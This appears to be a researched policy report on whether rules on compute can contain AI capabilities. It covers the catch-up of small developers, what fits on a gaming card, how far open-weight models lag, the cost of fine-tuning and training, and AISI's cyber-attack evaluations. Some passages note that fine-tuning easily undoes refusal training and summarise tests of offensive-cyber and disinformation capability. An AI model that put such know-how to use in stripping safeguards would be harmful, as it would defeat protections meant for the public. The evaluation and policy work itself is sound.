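But a small improvement near a ceiling can still be valuable. Tucker and colleagues consider a system that performs a task correctly with probability p. On average it completes p ÷ (1 − p) tasks before its first error. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases this number from 99 to 999. Someone who needs a long series of correct steps would pay a lot for that difference.

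### The case that small developers catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even exponentially growing budgets will eventually give the leaders little advantage. Their "meek models" are models trained on a small, fixed budget. They start from a scaling law for the error in predicting text:

error = 1,070 ÷ C^0.155 + 1.7

C is effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, and 1.7 is the error that remains however large C becomes. Two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, better hardware (1.4-fold) and better methods (2.8-fold) multiply both developers' effective compute by about 3.9. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

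At the start, compute could still remove 0.85 of each developer's error. The part that remains shrinks to 81% of its previous value each year for the small developer (1 ÷ 3.92^0.155), and to 66% for the leader. After t years the gap between them is:

gap = 0.85 × (0.81ᵗ − 0.66ᵗ)

The gap widens at first because the leader improves faster. It then narrows because the leader has little error left to remove.

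| Years | Leader's spending, as a multiple of the small developer's | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 |

By year 20 the leader would be spending about $110 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy. The argument does not depend on spending reaching that level. Gundlach and colleagues also modelled spending growth that slows or stops after five years, and the gap barely changed. The timing of the peak is less certain, since with an older scaling law the gap peaks after about ten years instead of 3.3.

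The small developer can fall further behind in time even as the gap in error narrows. On the same assumptions, its model in year 10 is as good as the leader's was in year 5.2, and its model in year 20 is as good as the leader's was in year 10.4. Between years 10 and 20, the gap in error falls to about a seventh of its earlier size, but the delay grows from about five years to almost ten. If a capability appears at a fixed level of error, the delay matters more than the gap in error.

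The evidence from real models is mixed. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best available, the gap on a test of knowledge and reasoning closed quickly. This supports their prediction that people who only run models will catch up sooner than people who train them. For training, they had to use parameter count as a rough substitute for compute. The gap seemed constant or growing, though they considered the data inconclusive. A later brief from MIT IDE (2026) says that models with far fewer resources are now approaching the best ones. The 2025 data supports this claim better for running models than for training them.

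The scaling law also describes learning from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on AI-generated data, because these models may learn skills that are not in the text. This is a serious limitation, since leading developers now rely heavily on both methods.

### Which leads fade and which last

Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three authors of the meek-models paper, extend the argument from prediction error to other measures of performance. Let P(C) be a model's score when its developer has effective training compute C. The score never falls as compute increases. Both developers start with C₀. The small developer's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor, b. After t years, the gap in their scores is:

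P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

A measure is "meek" if this gap approaches zero in the long run for any starting point and any growth rates above 1. Otherwise it is "mighty". Every measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, is meek because both scores rise towards the same limit.

If a measure has no upper limit, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. This result assumes a technical condition on how smoothly the measure grows. If a score rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap is t × ln(b ÷ a), which increases every year.

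The same model can look much more capable on one measure than on another. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the leaders' horizon doubles every seven months. They compare the leaders with a developer that matched GPT-4 in March 2023 and has kept its budget constant since. This developer follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. The table applies their formulas to three dates.

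| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Fixed-budget developer's time horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget developer's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | More than 99.9% | 97% |

By year ten, a customer who only needs one-hour tasks would barely notice the difference, but one who wants to hand over a year-long project would still need the leader's model. Fogelson and colleagues present these curves as stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and recent models' horizons have grown faster than they assume. The fixed-budget developer is still spending as much as GPT-4 cost, so it does not represent an individual with a gaming card.

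The theorems concern the long run and give no dates. On a meek measure the gap usually widens before it narrows, and the leaders may stay well ahead for many years. The results require everyone to keep benefiting from better hardware and methods. Secrecy can slow this shared progress without changing the eventual result, but if progress stopped entirely, a developer with a fixed budget would stop improving. The classification is the same if the leader's compute grows as a power of time, which is slower than exponential growth, although convergence takes longer.

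### What kind of measure fits a dangerous capability

Fogelson and colleagues suggest asking whether most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold. A model that can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon is already dangerous, and further improvement may add little to the danger. Because the threshold is fixed, many small developers may eventually reach it, though the leading developer's later models might help with defence.

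Other harms grow with the number of targets, the speed of an attack or the attacker's ability to adapt to a defender, and these may have no upper limit. In a direct contest, relative strength may be all that matters. Fogelson and colleagues do not cover pure rankings in their framework, but they note that a leader with a tiny advantage could still win every time.

Whether extra compute continues to improve results depends on the opponent. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer improves a program's results against people, but a stronger engine still wins more games against other programs. Similarly, a small developer's model will eventually be good enough to exploit a known flaw in software that nobody updates, but an attacker with an old model may never catch up with a network whose owner keeps improving its defences. One cyberattack can involve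 both kinds of task, so a broad label such as "cyber capability" is not enough to determine which measure is appropriate.

Expected harm can also grow while a percentage score improves. Suppose a model misbehaves half as often each year, but each failure does three times as much damage as the year before because the model is more capable. The failure rate approaches zero, while the expected harm grows by 50% a year.

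Fogelson and colleagues think government restrictions on compute could preserve a lasting gap in capabilities that have no upper limit. Restrictions only delay capabilities that have a threshold. In the example of the three developers, if a rule made compute ten times as expensive for the individual, they would reach capability X about 1.7 years later (ln 10 ÷ ln 3.9). If methods improve 16-fold a year instead of threefold, the delay is only about nine months.

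## What can be done today on compute that nobody oversees?

A person with one good gaming card can run AI models that roughly match the best ones from about a year earlier, and can fine-tune them for a new purpose. Such a card is far too weak to train a comparable model from scratch. Groups that pool computers over the internet have trained models, but by the end of 2025 their largest runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest commercial runs. The most capable models that run on diffuse hardware are therefore ones that a company trained on a large cluster and then published.

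### What fits on one card

Memory usually decides whether a card can run a model. The processor needs the model's parameters every time it produces a token, and it works much faster if they are all in the card's own memory. Epoch AI estimates the requirement by adding three things:

memory needed = weights + KV cache + overhead

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits, a parameter takes two bytes. Quantisation rounds the parameters to eight or four bits, which makes the model smaller but lowers its quality somewhat. Four-bit models average about 0.54 bytes per parameter. The KV cache holds intermediate results for the text the model has read and written so far, so the processor doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. It grows as the text gets longer. Overhead is the memory the supporting software needs.

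Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that sold for under $2,500 in 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI allows about 7.1 gigabytes for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2.1 gigabytes for overhead. That leaves 22.8 gigabytes for the weights:

22.8 billion bytes ÷ 0.54 bytes per parameter ≈ 42 billion parameters

Epoch AI rounds this to 40 billion. The same calculation gives about 27 billion for the older RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes.

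Reasoning models write much longer answers, sometimes averaging 20,000 tokens, and a cache of that length takes about 16 gigabytes. The table shows how the size of the largest model that fits on a 32-gigabyte card depends on precision and text length.

| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Largest model with 8,000 tokens | Largest model with 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 11 billion parameters | 7 billion |
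| 8-bit | 1 | 23 billion | 14 billion |
| 4-bit | 0.54 | 42 billion | 26 billion |

These limits are practical, not absolute. Cache size varies between models, and developers can shrink it. A user can also keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. This makes it fast, but the hardware must still hold all 35 billion because the next token may need a different 3 billion.

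### How far a gaming card is behind the frontier

In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card with the best models of any kind. On each of four measures, it fitted a straight line to each group's top scores over time and calculated the average gap between the two lines in months.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
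| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from several tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI puts the lag at 6 to 12 months. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, is a typical case. It scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, one percentage point less than OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier.

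The four results overlap, since the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In its data, Microsoft's Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, scored 57.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a level the frontier had passed only three months earlier. But on LM Arena it was rated below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which puts it at least 18 months behind. LM Arena voters may reward style as well as substance, so its ratings are imperfect too, but anyone who judged Phi-4 by GPQA-Diamond alone would still have badly overestimated it.

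Epoch AI's broader capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, allows a rough update for 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, fits on an RTX 5090 because its weights take up 19 gigabytes at four bits. It scores 144.9, between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released in February 2025, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released in April 2025, so it was 10 to 12 months behind the frontier. One model is weaker evidence than a trend across many, the uncertainty interval for its score runs from 141 to 151, and the tests used a version that Alibaba hosts rather than a compressed copy on a gaming card. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the lag for a single card has shrunk since 2025.

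### Models that need a server

The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier, but most of them are too large for a gaming card. Epoch AI finds that the leading open-weight model of any size has trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

To calculate this, its researchers found the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May 2026, then the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than it. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring, which is a generous test. If it must score strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed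 five months earlier.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models.

Other estimates are similar. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cited external data in December 2025 that put the gap at four to eight months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found in December 2026 that a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Comparisons over several years are less certain. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is tied to a particular period, so it is a mistake to judge all past models by a single set of tests.

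The next table applies the memory calculation to four open-weight models.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at four bits | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35 billion | 19 gigabytes | One 32-gigabyte gaming card |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 65 gigabytes | One H100 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 397 billion | 214 gigabytes | Three H100s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,510 gigabytes | About 20 H100s |

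Anyone may download Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, but it would not fit on the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would exempt. At four bits, the model needs more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on that cluster's 16 H100s, based on the parameter count in TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The gap between one card and a server is narrower for smaller models. A computer with 128 gigabytes of shared memory could hold gpt-oss-120b, though it would run slowly.

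More parameters do not always make a model much more capable. Qwen 3.5 Plus is 11 times the size of Qwen 3.5 Flash but scores only 1.2 points higher on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error.

Someone without a server can rent one, but the rented machine belongs to a cloud company that a government can oversee. The first people who can run an open-weight model are therefore usually those who own or rent servers. On these estimates, a model of similar ability that fits on one gaming card follows about half a year later.

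### The lag on cyber tasks

A general score can hide a weakness in one skill, and AISI has separately measured how far leading open-weight models lag the frontier on cyber tasks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The strongest open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has fewer tests of this kind, so it considers the network result weaker evidence. AISI also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked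 cyber skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

Later results are nearer the upper end of AISI's range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it averaged 32% on a test of developing software exploits, while the leading US models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 did complete the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, based on an Epoch AI index of cyber benchmarks.

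Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on cyber ones, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A US official has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced cyberattacks, so training data copied from its models would contain few examples of such attacks. The accusation is unproven, but if the explanation is right, a company that blocks dangerous requests also slows the spread of dangerous skills to companies that copy its models.

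The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results don't show that any of these models could break into a well-protected company this way. AISI also cautions against applying its results to other capabilities, so the four-month lag on cyber tasks could be different in biology.

### What small models can already do

In *Small models, big threats*, Prateek Puri of the American research organisation RAND defines a low-compute model as one with fewer than 30 billion parameters. A model of that size fits comfortably on a 32-gigabyte card when quantised.

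Puri averaged six test scores for each of more than 5,000 open-weight models on a public leaderboard, then tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. A tenfold fall would shrink a 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights take up 38 gigabytes at four bits, to less than 4 gigabytes, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

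This rate is probably an upper estimate of how fast useful models shrink. The highest score on the leaderboard was 52%, so 35% was well below the best that open models could do. Puri also acknowledges that some developers probably tuned their models for the tests. Epoch AI reports that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the tenfold fall probably describes the year before that rather than 2025.

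Puri also estimated how much compute an attacker would need for several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He started from real cases, worked out how much text, audio and imagery each involved, and measured the computation needed to generate it. He repeated the calculation with many assumptions to allow for uncertainty. Consumer-grade hardware was enough for nearly all the campaigns.

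He then measured some ordinary business and research jobs, such as transcribing customers' calls and predicting the structure of proteins. Each needed more compute than any of the campaigns. A limit strict enough to prevent the campaigns would therefore stop much legitimate work first.

The simulation shows that the hardware is sufficient, but it does not show that the campaigns would succeed. Puri assumes that small models are good enough and concedes that nobody has fully proven this, though he cites some supporting evidence, including a study in which a model with only 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. The result cannot be extended to biological weapons, because building one requires expert knowledge, while the campaigns mostly require large amounts of convincing material.

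### What scale still buys

A single card can run a capable model for one user who is willing to wait. More chips make it possible to run many copies, let each copy reason for longer, and get answers faster.

Copies need memory. They can share one set of weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a 40-billion-parameter model leaves room on an RTX 5090 for one conversation of 8,000 tokens. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, of which the weights take 21.6 and the overhead about 17:

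(640 − 21.6 − 17) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 85 conversations at once

A cluster of 100,000 H100s could hold about a million AI agents. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the AI hardware that companies are building could support more agents than the United States has workers.

Commercial services show the same difference in scale. Fireworks, a company that hosts models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is about 460 million tokens a second. If a gaming card could process 1,000 tokens a second by handling many requests together, matching Fireworks would take about 460,000 cards.

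Long reasoning takes time on a small machine. A card that generates 50 tokens a second needs almost seven minutes for an answer of 20,000 tokens, which is tolerable. But difficult tasks can require far more tokens. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours in its median run on one AISI test. This averages about 1,300 tokens a second, so most of the tokens were probably input rather than output. If only a tenth were output, the card would need about 41 hours to generate them. GPT-6.2 Astra is also almost certainly far too large to run on the card.

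Adding chips also increases speed, because each chip can hold part of the model and they can all read their parts at the same time. Speed matters little to someone who needs a single answer and can wait a day for it, but it matters much more for harms that grow with the number of targets or the speed of an attack.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) similarly argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running the model at scale still takes specialised hardware that most people cannot afford. Compute also constrains developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that developers with less compute can run fewer experiments, train only smaller models and serve fewer users.

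### Adapting a model

A small fine-tuning job can take far less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Consider a model with 10 billion parameters that its developer trained on a trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the original training took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of a hundred books, takes:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

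The fine-tuning used one hundred-thousandth of the compute of the original training. An RTX 4090 running at 30% of its peak speed performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second. It would finish the fine-tuning in less than two hours, while the original training would take it 19 years.

Memory is again the tighter limit on fine-tuning. Training every parameter takes several times as much memory as running the model, so people with a single card usually leave the original parameters fixed and train a small number of additional ones. Even loading a model as large as Kimi K3 to fine-tune it takes a room full of hardware.

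Because fine-tuning is so cheap, a developer cannot rely on safety training to protect a published model. Researchers showed this with Llama 2 Chat in 2023, and AISI still finds that people with access to the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards require the developer to control the service. A company that hosts its own model can monitor requests, ban users and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with copies that others have downloaded.

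Some kinds of adaptation take much more compute. Reinforcement learning is especially demanding because the model has to generate so many answers. In 2025 the American company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning over the internet to train INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. More than 800 machines contributed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

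This work suits slow connections because each machine can write answers independently. It can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so it doesn't have to wait for the newest one. In the INTELLECT-2 run, the machines writing answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Kryś and colleagues consider this kind of training particularly well suited to scattered hardware. But they also cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 appeared to do worse than the model it started from. They do not know whether the slow connections or other flaws in the method caused this.

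### Why training needs fast links

Training from scratch is much harder to spread over many small machines. In the usual method, called data parallelism, each machine holds a full copy of the model, and the machines must combine their corrections after every step.

Epoch AI calculates what this would involve for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. If each correction is a 32-bit number, and each machine both sends and receives a full set, one exchange takes:

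2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 bits ÷ (6 × 10⁷ bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek's training run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so communication alone would take more than 5,000 years. Each exchange would take less than ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

Newer methods exchange much less data. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each machine takes up to 500 training steps on its own before combining its changes with the others'. This cuts communication 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. Developers can also round the changes to fewer bits, send only the most important ones, or continue computing while the data is in transit.

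In the DeepSeek-V3 example, exchanging data 500 times less often cuts the communication time from 5,000 years to 10 years. Rounding the corrections from 32 bits to 4 cuts it further, to about 15 months. Every participant would still need a server large enough to hold the whole model, so these methods alone do not make gaming cards useful for such a run.

Another approach divides the model itself, so that each machine holds only a few of its layers. Pluralis Research, a start-up, has used this to train a model with 8 billion parameters, compressing the data that passes between layers by up to a hundredfold. The approach works better for larger models, because the computation in each layer grows faster than the data sent to the next one.

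These savings make training less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which moving from one group of machines to eight reduced performance as much as losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued, a run across 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a run in one data centre. But the experiments covered far fewer groups, and nobody has tested most of these techniques together at large scale.

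### The largest models trained over the internet

Kryś and colleagues propose separating two practices that are both called decentralised training. They call a run "distributed" if one company coordinates it across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" if many contributors combine their hardware without a central coordinator.

Distributed training mainly helps the largest companies, which struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how they could build several data centres near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare. Sites of that size are still governable compute.

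Decentralised training could use diffuse compute, but so far the runs have been small. INTELLECT-1, from 2024, was among the largest. Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using machines on several continents. The machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged data for 7 minutes, so communication took up only about a sixth of the run.

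The table compares these projects with the compute available on small hardware and with leading models. In the first two rows, the assumed speed is 30% of peak for the gaming card and 40% for the H100s.

| Hardware or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Fraction of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 for 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 1/1,900,000 |
| 16 H100s for 90 days | 4.9 × 10²² | 1/10,000 |
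| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 1/8,000 |
| Upper end of internet runs by December 2025 | 6 × 10²³ | 1/800 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1/25 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

A gaming card could train a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens in two weeks. This is useful for learning and research, but the model would be very weak by current standards. Two H100 servers in a single room could have matched, in less than four months, the compute that an international network of contributors used to train INTELLECT-1 in 2024.

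These models are also modest in quality. Kryś and colleagues note that they do worse than other models of the same size. This is partly because they received less training. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its capabilities index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. INTELLECT-1's estimated score is close to that of a much smaller Alibaba model trained with a similar amount of compute, which suggests that the slow connections did not waste much compute.

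The start-ups hoped to progress faster. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the start-ups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. Their reported goal was to train models as good as o3 by the end of that year. Prime Intellect's next large project, INTELLECT-3, was a fine-tuning run in an ordinary data centre.

Even so, the compute used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in the largest runs overall has recently grown 5-fold a year. The biggest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 was Covenant AI's Templar, which was training a 72-billion-parameter model. It performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, roughly a 300th of the capacity of a leading data centre. At that rate, it would perform almost 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, more than twice the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. This total is probably a better guide to what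 was possible in 2026 than the runs already finished, though some of the compute would go to making up for slow network links.

Epoch AI expects a shortage of contributors to limit these projects more than the technology does, and doubts that they will reach the frontier this decade. Its most relevant comparison is with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At the project's peak, volunteers contributed about 280,000 GPUs, which together performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In 100 days, a network of that speed could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is very different from training a model, so the same volunteers would probably have achieved much less training.

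## When does a dangerous capability become too accessible to regulate?

Rules on compute can keep a capability out of reach only while people need large, visible hardware to get it. This protection fails in stages because people with a few servers can usually run a dangerous model years before they could train one. An open-weight model completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network about four months after the first closed model did. If progress continues at published rates, 16 H100s could train a model as good as xAI's Grok 4 sometime between late 2027 and late 2033.

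### Running, adapting and training

A crossing date is the date from which diffuse compute is enough for a given capability. The *running date* is when people can first run a finished model that has the capability. The *adapting date* is when they can first fine-tune an existing model to add the capability or to stop the model refusing to use it. The *training date* is when they can first train a model with the capability from scratch.

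Hardware exempt from regulation can be able to run or fine-tune a model long before it could train one. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would exempt could run gpt-oss-120B from the day OpenAI published it, but would need 25 years to train it. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take at most 6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷, or 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the same chips could do in about 20 minutes.

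The running date usually comes first because anyone with enough hardware to train or adapt a model can normally also run it. A possible exception is a model that becomes dangerous only when it reasons for a very long time. *The Closing Window* notes that if this takes a lot of compute, only large clusters may be able to do it, and those would already be monitored.

The running date depends on access to the weights as well as on hardware. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough memory can run the model immediately. If the developer keeps them secure, outsiders have nothing to run until they can train their own model, so the running date may be as late as the training date. Theft of the weights can bring the running date forward without warning. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

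In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week. Other researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to make a chatbot called Alpaca. In the 80,000 Hours interview that year, Heim cited Alpaca as a sign that once a strong model exists, people can approach its abilities cheaply. The leak let people run and adapt models of that quality sooner, but it didn't change when they could train one from scratch.

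Growth rates cannot predict a leak or a company's decision to publish. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed its open-weight model GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This delayed the running date by the same amount, but a decision not to publish could have delayed it by years unless another developer released a similar model.

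### Calculating the training date

The training date is easier to estimate. Let C be the number of operations needed today to train a model with the capability, and B the number that diffuse hardware can perform. Better methods divide the requirement by a each year, and better hardware multiplies the budget by h. After t years the requirement is C ÷ aᵗ and the budget is B × hᵗ. They are equal when:

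(a × h)ᵗ = C ÷ B

Taking logarithms gives:

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(a × h)

Epoch AI estimates C at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. Sixteen H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed give a B of 4.9 × 10²² FLOP. The ratio is about 10,200, and its natural logarithm is 9.23. If methods improve threefold a year and h is 1, the answer is 9.23 ÷ 1.10, or 8.4 years.

Here h is 1 because the draft treaty sets its limit in terms of performance. When chips get faster, fewer of them fit under the limit, so the exempt cluster gets no more powerful. A limit on the number of chips would let the exempt cluster speed up with each new generation. A limit in dollars would let its performance grow with price performance, about 1.3-fold a year.

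The same calculation can be done for one gaming card, the RTX 4090. Its export-control score of about 5,300 corresponds to a peak of roughly 330 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% of that speed, the card performs 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations in 90 days, about 1/650,000 of Grok 4's total. The table uses four of the published estimates for *a*.

| Diffuse hardware, used for 90 days | 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 16-fold | 60-fold |
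|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, limit fixed in performance | 8.4 years | 5.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |
| The same budget in dollars, buying newer chips | 6.8 years | 4.5 years | 3.0 years | 2.1 years |
| One RTX 4090 | 12.2 years | 7.5 years | 4.8 years | 3.3 years |
| One newer card at the same price | 9.8 years | 6.5 years | 4.4 years | 3.1 years |

Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the exempt cluster would reach Grok 4's level in late 2027 at the fastest rate and in late 2033 at the slowest. The RTX 4090 would reach it between late 2028 and 2037.

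Most of this spread comes from a. Raising a from threefold to sixtyfold shifts the exempt cluster's date by six years. A tenfold error in C or B moves the date by 2.1 years at the threefold rate and by less than seven months at the sixtyfold rate. Running the cluster for 180 days instead of 90 would bring the date forward by less than eight months at any rate in the table.

Grok 4 may also be an inefficient starting point. GPT-5 matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, and starting from GPT-5 instead brings the date forward by about a year and a half at the threefold rate and by five months at the sixtyfold rate.

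Grok 4 is a convenient example because its compute has been estimated, and using it does not imply that it is catastrophically dangerous. If a dangerous capability needed a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4, the exempt cluster would take another 4.2 years to reach it at the threefold rate, or 1.1 years at the sixtyfold rate. Nobody knows C for a capability that no model yet has.

### What the formula leaves out

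The formula counts only operations, not memory. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory could train a model of at most a few billion parameters, and a model that small may never hold the knowledge stored in Grok 4, however much methods improve. The dates for a single card are therefore much less believable than those for 16 H100s, which together have 1,280 gigabytes.

It also treats a as the same for everyone. But leading companies keep many methods secret, and the experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that small training runs may gain less from the published ones. A small developer also needs training data, skilled staff and compute for failed experiments.

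The estimate also leaves out factors that make the real date earlier. A developer might pool many small clusters, for example. At the speed Epoch AI measured in late 2025, Covenant AI's Templar network could perform almost 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. With that much compute, the wait for a model like Grok 4 falls to about 3.8 years at the threefold rate, ignoring any losses from slow links. A hidden cluster larger than the legal limit would have a similar effect.

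Fine-tuning published models or distilling stronger ones also shortens the wait. The higher estimates of *a* already include some distillation, so adding the full saving again would count part of it twice. If governments halted frontier training, there would be no new frontier models to distil, and *a* might fall, which would make the dates in the table later.

### A test on cyberattacks

Cyberattacks allow a check on the running date, because evaluators have given closed and open-weight models the same task. AISI estimates that its 32-step simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in results that AISI published in April 2026.

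Kimi K3 has since completed it. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that the company later released them. The weights therefore became downloadable 3 to 4 months after Mythos Preview's result, a slightly shorter gap than the 4 to 7 months AISI had measured for earlier open-weight models.

Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is weak evidence that the lag has shrunk, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. A model with a 5% success rate would have about a 40% chance of completing the network at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, the best of which finished in six or seven attempts out of ten. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in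 Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws.

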